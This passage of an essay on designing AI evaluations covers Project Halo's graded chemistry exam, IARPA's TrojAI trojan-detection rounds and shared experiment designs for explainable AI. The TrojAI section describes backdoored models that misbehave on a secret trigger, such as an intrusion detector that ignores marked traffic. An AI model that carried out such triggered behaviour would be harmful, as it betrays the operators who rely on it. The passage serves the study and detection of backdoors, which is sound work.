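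A team could also cheat, or help its system without meaning to, by including part of the solution when it translated a question into formal language. Vulcan had a committee compare every translation with the English. The criterion was that a student fluent in both languages should not be able to infer anything from the translation that she couldn't infer from the original. DARPA's evaluator would have needed a similar rule for its common problems, since each team would have had to prepare the data for its own method.

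Three chemistry professors then graded every answer twice, once for correctness and once for the quality of the justification. The exam had 168 parts that they could mark separately, so the three systems required

168 × 2 × 3 systems × 3 graders = 3,024 marks

The marking took three people, rather than the thousands DARPA would have needed, because the professors judged the explanations directly, without having anyone use them for a task.

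Most of the graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, which is comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale and close to the average student's result. They agreed much less about the justifications, so Vulcan considered training future graders to be more consistent. On the multiple-choice questions, all three professors thought SRI's justifications were the best and Cycorp's were the hardest to understand.

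SRI and Ontoprise had mostly written templates for their explanations in advance, while Cycorp's system composed its English automatically and explained even trivial steps. Some of its justifications were more than 16 pages long. The professors rarely found mistakes in them, but complained that the important chemistry was buried. The professors' marks therefore measured how well the systems explained chemistry to a reader who wanted the main points quickly. A developer looking for an error in the system's reasoning might have preferred the longer justifications.

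The justification scores also depended on the answers. A system that couldn't answer a question gave no justification and lost both marks, and a wrong answer rarely came with a convincing justification. To compare the explanations alone, the evaluator could have used only the questions that all three systems answered correctly.

After the exam, the teams improved their systems and ran the same questions again. This helped them find faults, but a higher score on the second run would have been weak evidence of progress, since the teams had studied the questions. *Project Halo Update* describes a later system, AURA, which lets experts in physics, chemistry and biology build the knowledge base themselves. Other users then asked it new questions, so the experts couldn't tailor the knowledge base to their own questions.

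### TrojAI's successive rounds

A single locked exam suits a six-month pilot, but a programme that runs for years has to test its teams repeatedly, and each test reveals something about how to pass the next. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, faced this problem in TrojAI, which began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes its aim as finding trojans, which are hidden changes to an AI model that make it misbehave when a particular trigger appears. For example, an intrusion detection system with a trojan might ignore any network traffic that carries a secret pattern.

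TrojAI evaluated trojan detectors rather than explanations for users, but its test resembles the benchmarks with planted answers. The evaluators built some models with trojans and some without, and each team's detector had to tell them apart. The evaluators didn't let the teams examine the test models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted the results on a public leaderboard.

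A team can still overfit to withheld data if it can submit many detectors and see every score. Suppose the test contains 100 models, half of them with trojans, and a team submits 50 detectors that guess at random. Each detector will get about 50% right, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 50 will, on average, score about 61% by chance.

On a new set of models, that detector would fall back to about 50%. TrojAI ran successive rounds with different kinds of models, including image classifiers, language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning. A detector that scored well through luck or some peculiarity of one round would be unlikely to do well in the next. The evaluators were still concerned enough about overfitting to analyse it separately in the final report.

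Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked well on image models often failed on language models, and that teams had to do significant work to move from one domain to another. This supports the suspicion that adaptation also took substantial work in DARPA's programme, although a trojan detector is very different from software that gives an analyst explanations.

The rounds also showed that the best approach depends on the size of the model. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, was fast and did best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with. On large models, the traces of a trojan became too faint. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the trojan, takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. An evaluator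 who had tested only small models might have recommended weight analysis instead.

The planted trojans were an imperfect answer key, because models can also develop weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too, but if a detector flags such a model, the flag counts as a mistake because nobody planted a trojan there. The auditors of language models had the same problem with quirks that Llama already had before anyone trained it to misbehave.

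Gunning suggested to DARPA's bidders that a good problem might grow into an open, international competition. TrojAI came close to this by publishing its datasets and leaderboard. Researchers around the world used the datasets, but participation was lower than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

TrojAI could keep its common test through so many changes because every detector, however it works, is used to answer the same question about a model, and a computer can check the answer. Project Halo's systems all wrote an answer and a justification in English, which a chemist could read. DARPA's teams produced heat maps, narratives, training examples and annotated flight paths, and the evaluator could compare these only by watching people use them.

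### Sharing the design of a study

An evaluator who can't give every team the same problem can still give them the same experiment to run on their own problems. In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer science seminar centre in Germany, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) describes the results.

The group first had to agree on what to measure. One participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable systems, many of which overlapped or had several names. The group defined a much shorter list of criteria and recorded whether each is measured from the model or from people, and whether the measurement is objective or subjective. A study that measures both perceived and actual understanding, for example, can identify users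 who overestimate their understanding.

The group then matched criteria to uses. To find out whether explanations help someone improve a model, an evaluator should mainly measure the improved model's performance. An auditor who has to certify a model needs to understand it, and needs explanations that are stable and faithful to the model and that cover as many cases as possible. The auditor and the model won't be working together, so their joint performance doesn't matter.

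One of the group's case studies concerns a model that sorts medical images into five types of tumour and tends to confuse types 2 and 3. The experiment runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers split the images into three sets and train a model, possibly a flawed one, on the first.
2. A medical expert looks at the model's results on the second set and suggests corrections.
3. The developers retrain the model with the corrections.
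4. They measure its accuracy on the third set, which nobody has used before.

Some experts would see explanations in the second step and others would not. The difference in score between the two groups' final models measures what the explanations contributed. The experts could receive heat maps, prototypes, similar past cases or near misses, since the score doesn't depend on the form of the explanation. Because the final images are new, an expert who only corrects individual labels in the second set will improve the model less than one who recognises why it confuses the two types.

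Another team could use the same four steps for truck clips, with an intelligence analyst as the expert. It would have to replace the images, the model and the expert, but could keep the comparison and the score. This is much less work than moving an explanation method to another team's problem.

Some of the group's proposed measures need more detail before teams can share them. One is the switch rate, which records how often people change their own answer after seeing that the system disagrees:

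switch rate = answers changed to the system's / cases of disagreement

A switching rate of 50% could mean that people switched whenever the system was right and never when it was wrong, or the reverse. To measure appropriate reliance, the evaluator has to require separate rates for the system's correct and incorrect answers in the shared design.

The group's case studies are plans, and Stumpf and colleagues do not report a trial in which several teams used one design. Nava Tintarev, another participant, noted that few researchers have repeated each other's experiments on explainable AI. Teams often discover how many details a report left out only when they repeat the study.

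If a shared design works, it allows an evaluator to combine results. Suppose that all 14 pairs in DARPA's programme had compared 50 people with explanations and 50 without, each making 20 decisions. A single study would estimate the gain with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The average of the 14 gains would have a standard error of about

2 / √14 ≈ 0.5 points

so the evaluator could detect an average gain of about 1.5 points, which would be invisible in most of the individual studies. This would show whether the programme's explanations had helped on the whole. It would not identify the best method, and if the gains differed a lot between problems, the average would be a poor forecast for a new one.

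A shared design can also require the teams to report the same background facts, such as the AI's accuracy. Haag could not test the effect of AI accuracy across published studies. If all 14 pairs had recorded it, along with users' accuracy without explanations, the evaluator could have looked for a pattern, though only a strong one would show up in 14 results.

Teams still compete on common problems when a computer can do the scoring. The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, in which outside teams tried to locate circuits and variables inside language models, needed no human study participants. Trying a new method there takes computing time and some programming, and the entrants had already chosen to work on that problem.

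For explanations meant for people, an evaluator could combine the two arrangements. Every team would use the shared design on its own problem, and teams whose problems already overlapped would also attempt a common one. In DARPA's programme, three teams would have shared a StarCraft II problem and four a visual question answering problem. With three conditions per team, one control group per problem and 50 people in each condition or control group, the common tests would have needed (7 × 3 + 2) × 50 = 1,150 people. No team would have had to adapt its method to an unfamiliar kind of task.
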